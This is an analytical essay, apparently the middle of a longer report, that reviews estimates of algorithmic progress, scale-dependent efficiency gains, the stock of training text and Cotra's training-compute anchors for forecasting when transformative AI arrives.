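A comparison with experiments suggests a larger error. Researchers who trained models of different sizes with the same methods found a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. If 0.37 is right, their study overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, and a halving time of eight months would become six years, longer than any Cotra assumed. Whitfill called the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale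 of the models in their data.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much developers differ. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

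They estimated b at 0.79. Between the first and last of three periods, the left-hand side rose by 0.69 at constant compute, so shared progress was worth

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5 times more compute

The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, which gives a rate of roughly 3.5 times per year. The most efficient developer needed 61 times less compute than small developers to reach the same score. Even among models from the same developer, efficiency differed by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

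This estimate allows for lasting differences between developers and still comes out close to 3 times per year, so those differences alone probably don't cause a ninefold error. The large variation within each developer's models could still bias the estimate. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, which would make progress look too fast. That result was not statistically significant, so the direction of any bias is still unknown.

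### Gains that grow with scale

A single yearly rate is also misleading if a method saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), when they looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. Starting from a small modern transformer, they swapped in older optimizers, learning-rate schedules, normalisation methods and other parts, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the newer components reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains gives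 21.7. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. In both, the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9 fell as a power of compute, C:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer with older components: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

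Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C FLOP:

gain = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.328

The efficiency gain over LSTMs is about 30-fold at 10¹⁷ FLOP and about 1,300-fold at 10²² FLOP. A developer who adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only trained larger models would therefore seem to have better algorithms every year when compared with LSTMs.

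The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow about equally. Following the older rule wastes little compute in small runs but a lot in large ones.

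For the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the 2020 rule | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360 times** | **100%** |

The top two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, which is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarizes an earlier version of the work, puts the top two changes' share at 91% for a run of about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

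The main objection is that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation extrapolates a fitted line by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. The two algorithmic changes would still account for most of the gain, but only if the fitted lines stay straight over the extrapolated range.

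The formula may overstate the gain. At 10¹⁹ FLOP it gives a gain of about 130, whereas Sanderson and colleagues, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated 20 to 50 at around that scale. Researchers have also worked for years on scaling transformers but very little on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two.

Other evidence suggests that the reconstruction leaves out some scale dependence. The reconstruction treats mixture-of-experts designs as a twofold gain at any scale, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimated 7-fold and 20-fold gains, both increasing with compute. The experiments are good evidence that some important gains grow with scale, but they show only roughly how much.

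### Better data

Most estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for much of what forecasters attribute to algorithms. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on large amounts of synthetic data (text generated by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

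Companies also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply such data, at around $1 billion each. Millidge acknowledged that the argument rests mostly on experience in the field, and so proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

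Using the newest data and recipe together improved efficiency only 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains seem to overlap considerably. Patel and Han called them mostly independent, but based this on benchmark scores at a single level of compute, not on the compute saved.

Their rate is well below the usual estimate of 3 times per year. They suggested that their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale, and they had not tested synthetic data or better tokenizers. They also warned that filtering out poor text may help large models less. A large model can learn from text of mixed quality, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to train on it many times. The gain from better data could therefore shrink with scale, while the transformer's advantage grows.

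A cost comparison gives a similar rate. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the hardware better, 5 from learning algorithms and 8 from data. Learning algorithms and data together give a 40-fold saving over seven years, or 1.7 times per year. Savings from better use of hardware already appear in estimates of training compute, so a forecaster who included them in algorithmic efficiency would count them twice.

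Some of the largest compute savings come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model BERT with about 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Like other advantages of catching up, these savings would not be available to the developer of the first transformative model.

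Training data probably explain the high estimates from benchmarks better than they explain the 2024 estimate from loss. A model trained on exam-style questions should do better on exams, but it won't necessarily predict old Wikipedia articles any better. If developers gained much of their efficiency by choosing data to suit the benchmarks, Cotra had reason to lengthen her halving times, although nobody has measured how large the adjustment should be.

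### What this means for the crossing rule

The crossing rule multiplies training compute by an efficiency factor that depends only on the year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that this requires algorithmic progress to be equally useful at every scale. They cite Gundlach and colleagues' work, in which efficiency grows 1.5 times per year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. If developers get the faster rate only by training larger models, slower growth in compute will also slow efficiency gains.

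This can be written, in OOM per year, as

efficiency growth = a + s × compute growth

Here a is the progress that would occur at a fixed scale, and s is the extra efficiency gained with each OOM of compute. Suppose compute grows 5-fold per year (0.70 OOM), measured efficiency grows 3-fold per year (0.48 OOM), and the remaining gap to the training requirement is 8 OOM, about what it was in 2025 for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The table shows how long it takes to close the gap if compute keeps growing at that rate, slows to 1.7-fold per year (0.23 OOM), the rate Cotra's values imply, or stops growing.

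| Source of efficiency gains | a | s | Compute grows 5 times per year | Compute grows 1.7 times per year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 0.477 | 0 | 7 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| Half from scale | 0.239 | 0.34 | 7 years | 15 years | 33 years |
| 88% from scale | 0.057 | 0.60 | 7 years | 19 years | 140 years |

All three cases look the same while compute grows fivefold each year, so past data cannot easily distinguish them. Once compute growth slows, they differ by up to eight years. Cotra's model is vulnerable to choosing the wrong case because it assumes that compute growth slows sharply after 2025.

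Forethought makes a similar comparison with figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, but would have improved 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The halving time would then have been 13 months instead of 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain still comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

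The bottom row of the table is an extreme case because 88% is a share of progress relative to LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of improvement depends heavily on this baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but shows no improvement relative to ordinary transformers after the initial twofold gain.

Cotra's baseline is the methods of 2020, when GPT-3 was already a transformer, so an efficiency factor that includes the transformer's growing lead over LSTMs is too high for her forecast. Rebalancing parameters and data does improve on that baseline. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it multiplies efficiency by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and by about 45 at 10²⁵ FLOP, if developers would otherwise have kept to the 2020 rule for balancing the two. Developers can make this correction only once,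 though the gain is larger for larger training runs.

The rates at a fixed small scale, 1.5 and 1.57 times per year, are only slightly faster than the 1.41 Cotra assumed for her medium-horizon anchor, so her figure describes small-scale progress fairly well, although she chose it for other reasons. A rate of 3 times per year is still a reasonable input while compute grows quickly, but a forecaster who expects that growth to slow should use a lower rate.

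It is unclear how far to reduce the estimate. Ho noted in the review for Epoch AI that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Forethought adds that larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, so progress at future scales could be faster or slower than past rates suggest.

### Ho's estimate and how to narrow it

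Ho's best guess in that review, from February 2026, was 10 times per year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though Ho said the guess might change from day to day. A simple comparison of two OpenAI models implies a lower rate of 2 to 5 times per year. The newer model, gpt-oss-20b, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

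Ho also gave a reason to doubt the central figure of 10 times per year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be nearly a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Ho thought better data and scale-dependent gains helped explain such numbers but was not sure they were enough.

The interval is too wide to date a forecast precisely. With compute growing 5 times per year, an 8 OOM gap would close in about eight years at the low end and a little over three at the high end. Several experiments could narrow it:

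- **Larger scaling experiments.** Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. Repeating them with much more compute would show whether the LSTM and transformer lines stay straight.
- **Old and new data at several scales.** A larger version of Patel and Han's experiment could show whether the gains from data and from training recipes grow or shrink with compute. It could also include synthetic data and count the compute used to generate it.
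- **Random assignment.** Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, which would remove the bias from developers' own choices.
- **Post-training.** Researchers need to know how much compute developers use for post-training before they can measure how efficiency there is changing.

For the anchors model, the most useful experiment would be to train models with 2020 methods and data at several scales, up to the largest affordable scale, and compare them with current models. This would measure efficiency against Cotra's baseline. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs, but they may already have some of the results. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the training compute of their recent models, and they list efficiency estimates at several scales among the data they most want.

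## Measuring the stock of training data

A developer that can afford enough computation still needs something to train on, and Cotra's forecast assumes that it will be available.

### Data in the anchors model

In Cotra's formula for training compute, F × H × K × P^α, the model trains on K × P^α examples, and each lasts for the horizon, H. If the task is to judge whether a sentence is true, for instance, the horizon might be the length of the sentence, as Epoch AI explains. Cotra used 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. With her central value of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the model needs

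1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples

A person reading three tokens per second would take about 100 billion seconds to read the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. At that speed, the transformative model would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens at the shortest horizon Cotra considered, one second per example. This is more than 6,000 times as many as GPT-3 used. At 8.8 hours per example, the midpoint of the medium-horizon anchor, the model would need about 650 billion years of experience.

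She also worked through a smaller case, a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed about 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour, and estimated that the computation would cost $200 million. The same assumptions imply 65 billion hours of play, which she did not discuss.

No archive contains experience on this scale, so developers would have to generate it. Cotra imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds that ran much faster than real time, with people supplying only a tiny part of the data. She did not quantify how much a lack of suitable data or environments should lower her probabilities. The blog Cold Takes lists the difficulty of obtaining them among the factors her forecast leaves out.

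### The 2022 estimate

Language models train mostly on text, and the amount of text is easier to estimate. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the amount of text that exists with the amount in the largest training sets and projected when the training sets would grow as large as the existing stock.

The training set sizes came from an earlier Epoch AI study, *Trends in training dataset sizes*, which had enough data to estimate a trend only for language and vision. Language datasets had doubled about every 16 months, or grown by a factor of 1.7 per year. As of October 2022, the largest contained 2 trillion words.

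For the growth of the stock, they multiplied the world's population by the share of people online and assumed that each user writes a constant amount. This model matched the history of posts on Reddit better than a simple exponential or S-shaped curve did. It implies that the stock was growing by about 7% per year and that growth will slow to 1% by 2100. They estimated the stock's current size in five ways:

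| Method | Words |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 9.6 × 10¹³ |
| Indexed websites | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Popular platforms | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Output of all internet users | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Recorded speech | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| **Combined** | **7.4 × 10¹⁴ (6.9 × 10¹³ to 7.1 × 10¹⁶)** |

The combined interval spans a factor of 1,000, largely because of the two theoretical methods the researchers trusted least. They thought a single rich company could probably obtain 10¹⁴ words and all technology companies together 10¹⁵, and that reaching 10¹⁶ would take a worldwide effort to record phone calls, messages and meetings.

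Developers preferred filtered text, such as books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and well-liked web pages. To estimate how much of this high-quality text existed, Villalobos and colleagues looked at the make-up of three well-known training sets. They estimated the total text in digitised books, papers and public code, assumed that these would form 30 to 50% of a good training set, and scaled up to get 9 trillion words, with an interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

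"Will We Run Out of Data?" (2022) projected that training sets would use up the stock of high-quality text around the middle of 2024, and almost certainly before 2027. Lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is more than the central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence, so in one sense the high-quality forecast came true on time. But Meta had not run out of good text, because the definition of high quality had been too narrow.

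### The 2024 revision

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a revision under the same title, replaced the two categories with a single stock of usable public text. They estimated it in four steps:

1. **Size of the indexed web.** Google's index covers about 250 billion pages.
2. **Text per page.** An average page has about 2,000 tokens, so the indexed web holds about 500 trillion.
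3. **Quality.** After removing duplicates, developers can use perhaps 10 to 40% of web text without making the model noticeably worse.
4. **Repeated use.** Training on the same text several times is worth about as much as having three to five times more text.

The middle of these ranges gives roughly 400 trillion tokens. The published estimate is about 300 trillion, with an interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

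The third and fourth steps account for most of the change since 2022. Researchers had since found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as books and papers, and the web is far larger. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues also showed in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as new text, but the benefit fades after that.

To project demand, the researchers averaged two forecasts. One extends the historical growth of training sets, which they now put at 2.4 times per year. The other starts from a projection of training compute, C. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that a given amount of compute goes furthest with about 20 training tokens, D, for each parameter, N:

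C = 6 × N × D and D = 20 × N, so D = √(20 × C / 6)

Demand for text therefore grows with the square root of compute. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use

√(20 × 5 × 10²⁸ / 6) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

which is about the size of the stock that Villalobos and colleagues expected by then. Their median year for full use is 2028, and they consider it very likely by 2032.

Between the two versions, the estimate of usable text rose about 25-fold, from the equivalent of 12 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, but the projected date when the text runs out moved by only about four years. When demand grows 2.4 times per year, even a large error in the estimated stock makes little difference to that date.

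The growth rate matters more. Llama 3's training set would have to grow 20-fold to match the stock. That would take until early 2030 at 1.7 times per year, the rate in the 2022 version, or until late 2027 at 2.4 times per year. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a rate of 3.7 times per year for language datasets, which would have exhausted the stock around August 2026. That rate probably includes the years when language models were catching up with the frontier.

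The forecast also depends on how developers divide compute between parameters and text. They often train a smaller model on more text than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models cost less to run for customers. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version used about ten times the recommended ratio. If the largest models used five times the ratio, developers would reach the limit a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Will we run out of data?* compares three policies and projects that developers would use the full stock between 2025 and 2030, depending on the policy.

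### The forecast against late 2026

The largest training sets of known size are still much smaller than the stock. Epoch AI puts them at tens of trillions of words, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025. The leading American companies do not publish the size of their training sets.

Training compute gives a rough guide to dataset size. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the recommended ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run that size would use 41 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the stock. At five times that ratio, it would use 91 trillion. Any compute xAI spent on reinforcement learning would lower both figures.

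If training compute keeps growing fivefold per year, demand for text will grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, per year. Starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, demand would reach 300 trillion tokens around the beginning of 2028. The 2024 forecast is therefore still plausible, although a company could have used that much text sooner in a large unpublished run.

A data shortage can slow progress before developers run out of text, because they use the best text first. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It attributes the steady overall pace of progress in 2025 to new techniques, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. It does not measure the lost gains, so its argument is weaker evidence than an experiment.

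### Other sources of data

Training on the same text repeatedly will not postpone the date further, because the figure of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for repetition. Developers would need other material to postpone it.

**Synthetic text.** By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl. The difficulty is that models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose the variety of human writing, and adding more such text can help less or even do harm. Villalobos and colleagues report that mixing in human text reduces the problem. Two years later, Forethought still finds that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture of synthetic and human data.

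Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone. Essays and business plans are harder to check automatically.

Reinforcement learning environments are tasks with a built-in way to score the result, and a model produces new training data each time it attempts one. The scarce input is varied, well-checked tasks. The startup Mechanize builds environments from real software, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce financial models as examples. Forethought thinks skills learned this way still transfer only modestly to other kinds of work. If that continues, developers may need to build environments for most parts of any job they want to automate.

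**Private and licensed text.** Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 10¹⁵ tokens. Using all of this text would delay the data limit by only about a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy, and no single company controls all the text. Licences for published work add even less. In the 2022 estimate, all digitised books, scientific papers and public code came to roughly 3 to 4.5 trillion words, or 1 to 2% of the stock, so a developer would license such work mainly for its quality.

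Companies could pay people to write training data. Ten million people typing 40 words per minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the wages at hundreds of billions of dollars and considered the idea uneconomical. Companies now spend similar amounts on AI hardware, but people typing without a pause would produce little good text. Paying experts to write small amounts of difficult material is more sensible, and several companies do it.

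**Other media.** Villalobos and colleagues found that the stocks of images and video were too small to remove the limit. Scientific data is more plentiful. One forecast put genomic data at 2 to 40 million terabytes per year by 2025, but it is unclear how much such data would improve a language model.

### Whether data will limit scaling

The case for a limit is that the amount of text grows by a few percent per year while demand roughly doubles, so any plausible discovery of more text would soon be used up. The substitutes are strongest in mathematics, programming and games, where computers can check the answers, but a transformative model would need many other skills, some of which are rarely written down. For example, the internet contains plenty of finished code but little that shows how a good researcher chooses what to work on.

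Forethought adds that improving data may become harder once models match the best people. Until then, developers can filter human work or pay experts to demonstrate a skill. Beyond that level, they have nobody to copy and must use computation to produce examples better than any that exist.

The main argument against a limit is that developers may learn to do more with less data. People become competent with far less data than current models need, so much better learning methods are possible in principle. It is unclear how fast the methods are improving. In Ho and colleagues' central fit, the effective value of a token grew by a factor of about 2.5 per year, enough to replace the growth of training sets, but its split between data and parameters is unreliable. Forethought is also unsure how much data efficiency has improved.

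Forethought's own argument relies on AI systems becoming able to do AI research as well as people. They could then search for learning methods that need little data and test each method repeatedly on the same data. Such methods tend to transfer well between fields. For example, engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. A thousand people recording their work for four months would then supply over 300 years of experience of a job. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of this period of rapid progress.

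The argument is reasonable, but it assumes AI has already matched human researchers. Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay that milestone, which is closer to what Cotra was trying to date. The evidence so far suggests that within a few years the supply of public text will grow too slowly to meet developers' needs, and that they can continue for some time with generated data in fields where they can check results. Nobody has measured how far generated data will help in other fields.

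### Data limits in compute-based forecasts

The best-known recent update of Cotra's model, which Astral Codex Ten describes, replaces her growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements of spending, prices, run length and algorithmic progress, but still has no data limit. Epoch AI treats data as one of four constraints on scaling to 2030 in a separate analysis, which does not forecast transformative AI.

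The omission affects most of Cotra's anchors. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a run of 10³¹ FLOP, her median for the short-horizon anchor, would use about 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or 20 times the usable stock. The longer-horizon anchors require experience that public text does not contain. Better algorithms may reduce these amounts, but only if they save data as well as computation.

To see how much a data limit could matter, suppose that developers gain nothing from training runs larger than 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a size they reach in 2028. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 5.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) higher. Efficiency gains of 3 times per year since 2020 would cover 3.8 OOM by 2028, leaving a gap of 2 OOM. If compute could also keep growing fivefold per year, developers would close that gap in under two years. With efficiency gains alone, they would need about four years, or eight if half of those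 gains depend on larger training runs. A real limit would be less abrupt, because developers could still train larger models on the same text and add data from other sources.

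## The training requirement that no dataset measures

Every date from the crossing rule depends on the training requirement, and the figure of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is only the median of one of Cotra's six anchors. Researchers can't estimate the requirement by fitting a line to data, as they do for growth rates, because no developer has trained a transformative model. With ten more years of entries in Epoch AI's database, forecasters could estimate the growth rate more precisely but would learn little about the requirement, except that the training runs completed so far were too small.

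### How Cotra built the distribution

The table lists the anchors in order of the training compute they require, from least to most. The horizon is the length of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped.

| Anchor | Horizon | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | – | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
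| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon network | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | – | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | – | – | 10% | 100% |

Each anchor also has a wide range of its own, so the combined distribution gives noticeable probability to values from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. (Epoch AI's summary gives the short- and long-horizon anchors weights of 15% and 20%, but Cotra's own text has 20% and 15%.)

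The lifetime anchor starts with a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra raised this by three orders of magnitude, partly because models need far more experience than people do. By her count, GPT-3 had read for about 100 human lifetimes and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for 10,000.

She then adjusted every anchor for the fact that no company had yet trained a transformative model. She ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, but hardly affected the anchors with higher compute estimates.

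For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP/s), for 10¹⁶ seconds. She expected researchers could improve on evolution, for instance by using smaller populations, but did not lower her estimate, partly to make up for computation she might have missed.

Cotra had a more direct reason to doubt the genome anchor. If it were right, training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person would have cost only about $2 million in 2020, and nobody had trained such a model.

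The weights on the anchors are judgements. Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, would be enough, but could see how somebody might say a third. She put the chance that no anchor is enough at 10%, but thought one could defend 25%. If no anchor is enough, her model assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

The horizon is the hardest part to estimate. Cotra expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations lasting months or years, so training a model to have it might require waiting equally long for feedback. But a model might learn mostly from short tasks and need only a few long ones.

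In one of Cotra's examples, a fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to tasks of about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, a change that raises the training requirement by about five orders of magnitude. Cotra had no data from which to estimate q.

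### Barnett's objection

In 2022, Matthew Barnett argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that the report should only slightly reduce uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. He thought the training requirement was too uncertain, and that using single values for the other inputs hid further uncertainty. Before 2020 he had thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did not change his mind much. He still found it useful as a framework for other people's models and as a reply to forecasts that AI is centuries away.

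He also disputed a claim by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy that every way of running the analysis pointed to transformative AI this century. With Cotra's conservative settings, the median was right at 2100, so the claim was true "by the slimmest of margins".

Barnett expected a corrected forecast to be both wider and later, because he gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware assumption was too optimistic. Commenters made two main replies:

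- Extra uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, so it should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030.
- Specialised chips, better networking and less precise number formats could make computation for AI cheaper faster than the general price record suggested.

Later measurements support the second reply. Barnett expected prices to halve every three to four years or more slowly, whereas Epoch AI's studies mostly found halving times of 1.7 to 2.5 years. The first reply is right about the effect of adding uncertainty, but it does not refute Barnett's main point, because a wider distribution is less informative whichever direction it widens in.

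### How the two uncertainties combine

Since the wait until the crossing year is the gap in OOM divided by g, the OOM gained per year, an uncertainty of w OOM in the requirement makes the date uncertain by

w / g years

An uncertainty of 5 OOM is therefore 10 years at g = 0.5 and 5 years at g = 1. An error in the growth rate scales the whole wait, so if g is wrong by a small fraction e, the date moves by about e times the wait. When the two errors are independent, their combined effect is approximately

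√((w / g)² + (e × wait)²) years

Suppose the gap is 8 orders of magnitude, the requirement is uncertain by 5 orders of magnitude, and the growth rate is uncertain by 20%. The measured rate in the table combines training compute, which grows by a factor of 5 per year, with efficiency, which grows by a factor of 3.

| Growth rate | Wait | Uncertainty from the requirement | Uncertainty from the growth rate | Combined |
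|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, 0.36 OOM per year | 22 years | 13.9 years | 4.4 years | 14.6 years |
| Measured, 1.18 OOM per year | 6.8 years | 4.2 years | 1.4 years | 4.5 years |

Knowing Cotra's growth rate perfectly would have reduced the uncertainty only from 14.6 to 13.9 years. The much larger fall to 4.5 years occurs because growth was faster than she assumed. With faster growth, an error in the training requirement shifts the forecast by fewer years, but the requirement is still just as uncertain.

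The choice of 5 OOM is in line with Cotra's distribution. The medians of her six anchors have a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOM under her weights, and the range within each anchor adds to that.

This benefit lasts only as long as growth stays fast. If spending on the largest run grew 3.5 times per year from about $400 million, it would reach 1% of American GDP in a little over five years, and developers would have gained about 6 orders of magnitude by then. After that, gains would come only from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and each further order of magnitude would take about a year and a half instead of ten months. The date is therefore much less certain if the requirement is high than if it is low.

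### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to replace the anchors rather than refine them. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates the training requirement from how the loss of language models falls with compute. They assume that if a trained judge can't tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. For example, if a chess grandmaster needed 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program would probably play at about grandmaster level, because most games end in fewer moves.

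The calculation starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Barnett and Besiroglu treat its minimum loss, E, as the true unpredictability of human text, so a model's excess loss, L − E, measures how much its text differs from human text. An ideal judge who starts undecided gains, on average, L − E of evidence per token, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds. Being 90% sure means odds of 9 to 1, and real judges need more text than an ideal one by some "slowdown" factor s. The number of tokens a judge needs is then roughly

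k ≈ s × ln 9 / (L − E)

For a transformative task they chose writing scientific papers. The value of k needed is then about the length of a paper or more. Epoch AI polled its own staff and set an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for k, with a median of about 21,000. For s, the poll gave a median of 53. With the two medians,

L − E ≈ 53 × 2.2 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0055

With the scaling-law constants that Epoch AI used, and compute divided optimally between parameters and data, this takes about 10³⁴ FLOP. That is close to Cotra's medium-horizon median, even though the calculation does not rely on any comparison with the brain.

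The agreement is weak evidence, because the result depends so heavily on two guesses. In the scaling law, L − E falls with about the 0.15 power of compute, so

requirement ∝ (k / s)^6.5

A tenfold change in either k or s therefore moves the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOM). Together, the staff's ranges for k and s give the requirement a standard deviation of about 7 OOM, which is larger than the 3.5 OOM between the medians of Cotra's anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's range of more than 20 OOM, but their own distribution is at least as wide before they adjust it.

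An advantage of Barnett and Besiroglu's method is that researchers could measure s. They proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and recording when each volunteer became 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They also suggested testing the whole method on games such as chess and Go, where researchers already know how much compute developers needed. Cotra's anchors produce no comparable intermediate predictions.

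### From an upper bound to a date

The method gives only a soft upper bound, because a model can be competent without resembling a person. For example, a Go program can beat every human player and still be easy to distinguish from one. To get an estimate, Epoch AI reduced the probability of values near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers had already reached, and shrank every value's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original size. The second adjustment turns 10³⁴ into about 3 × 10³¹. Epoch AI thought the bound was probably too high by no more than a few orders of magnitude, but the choice of five-sevenths is a judgement.

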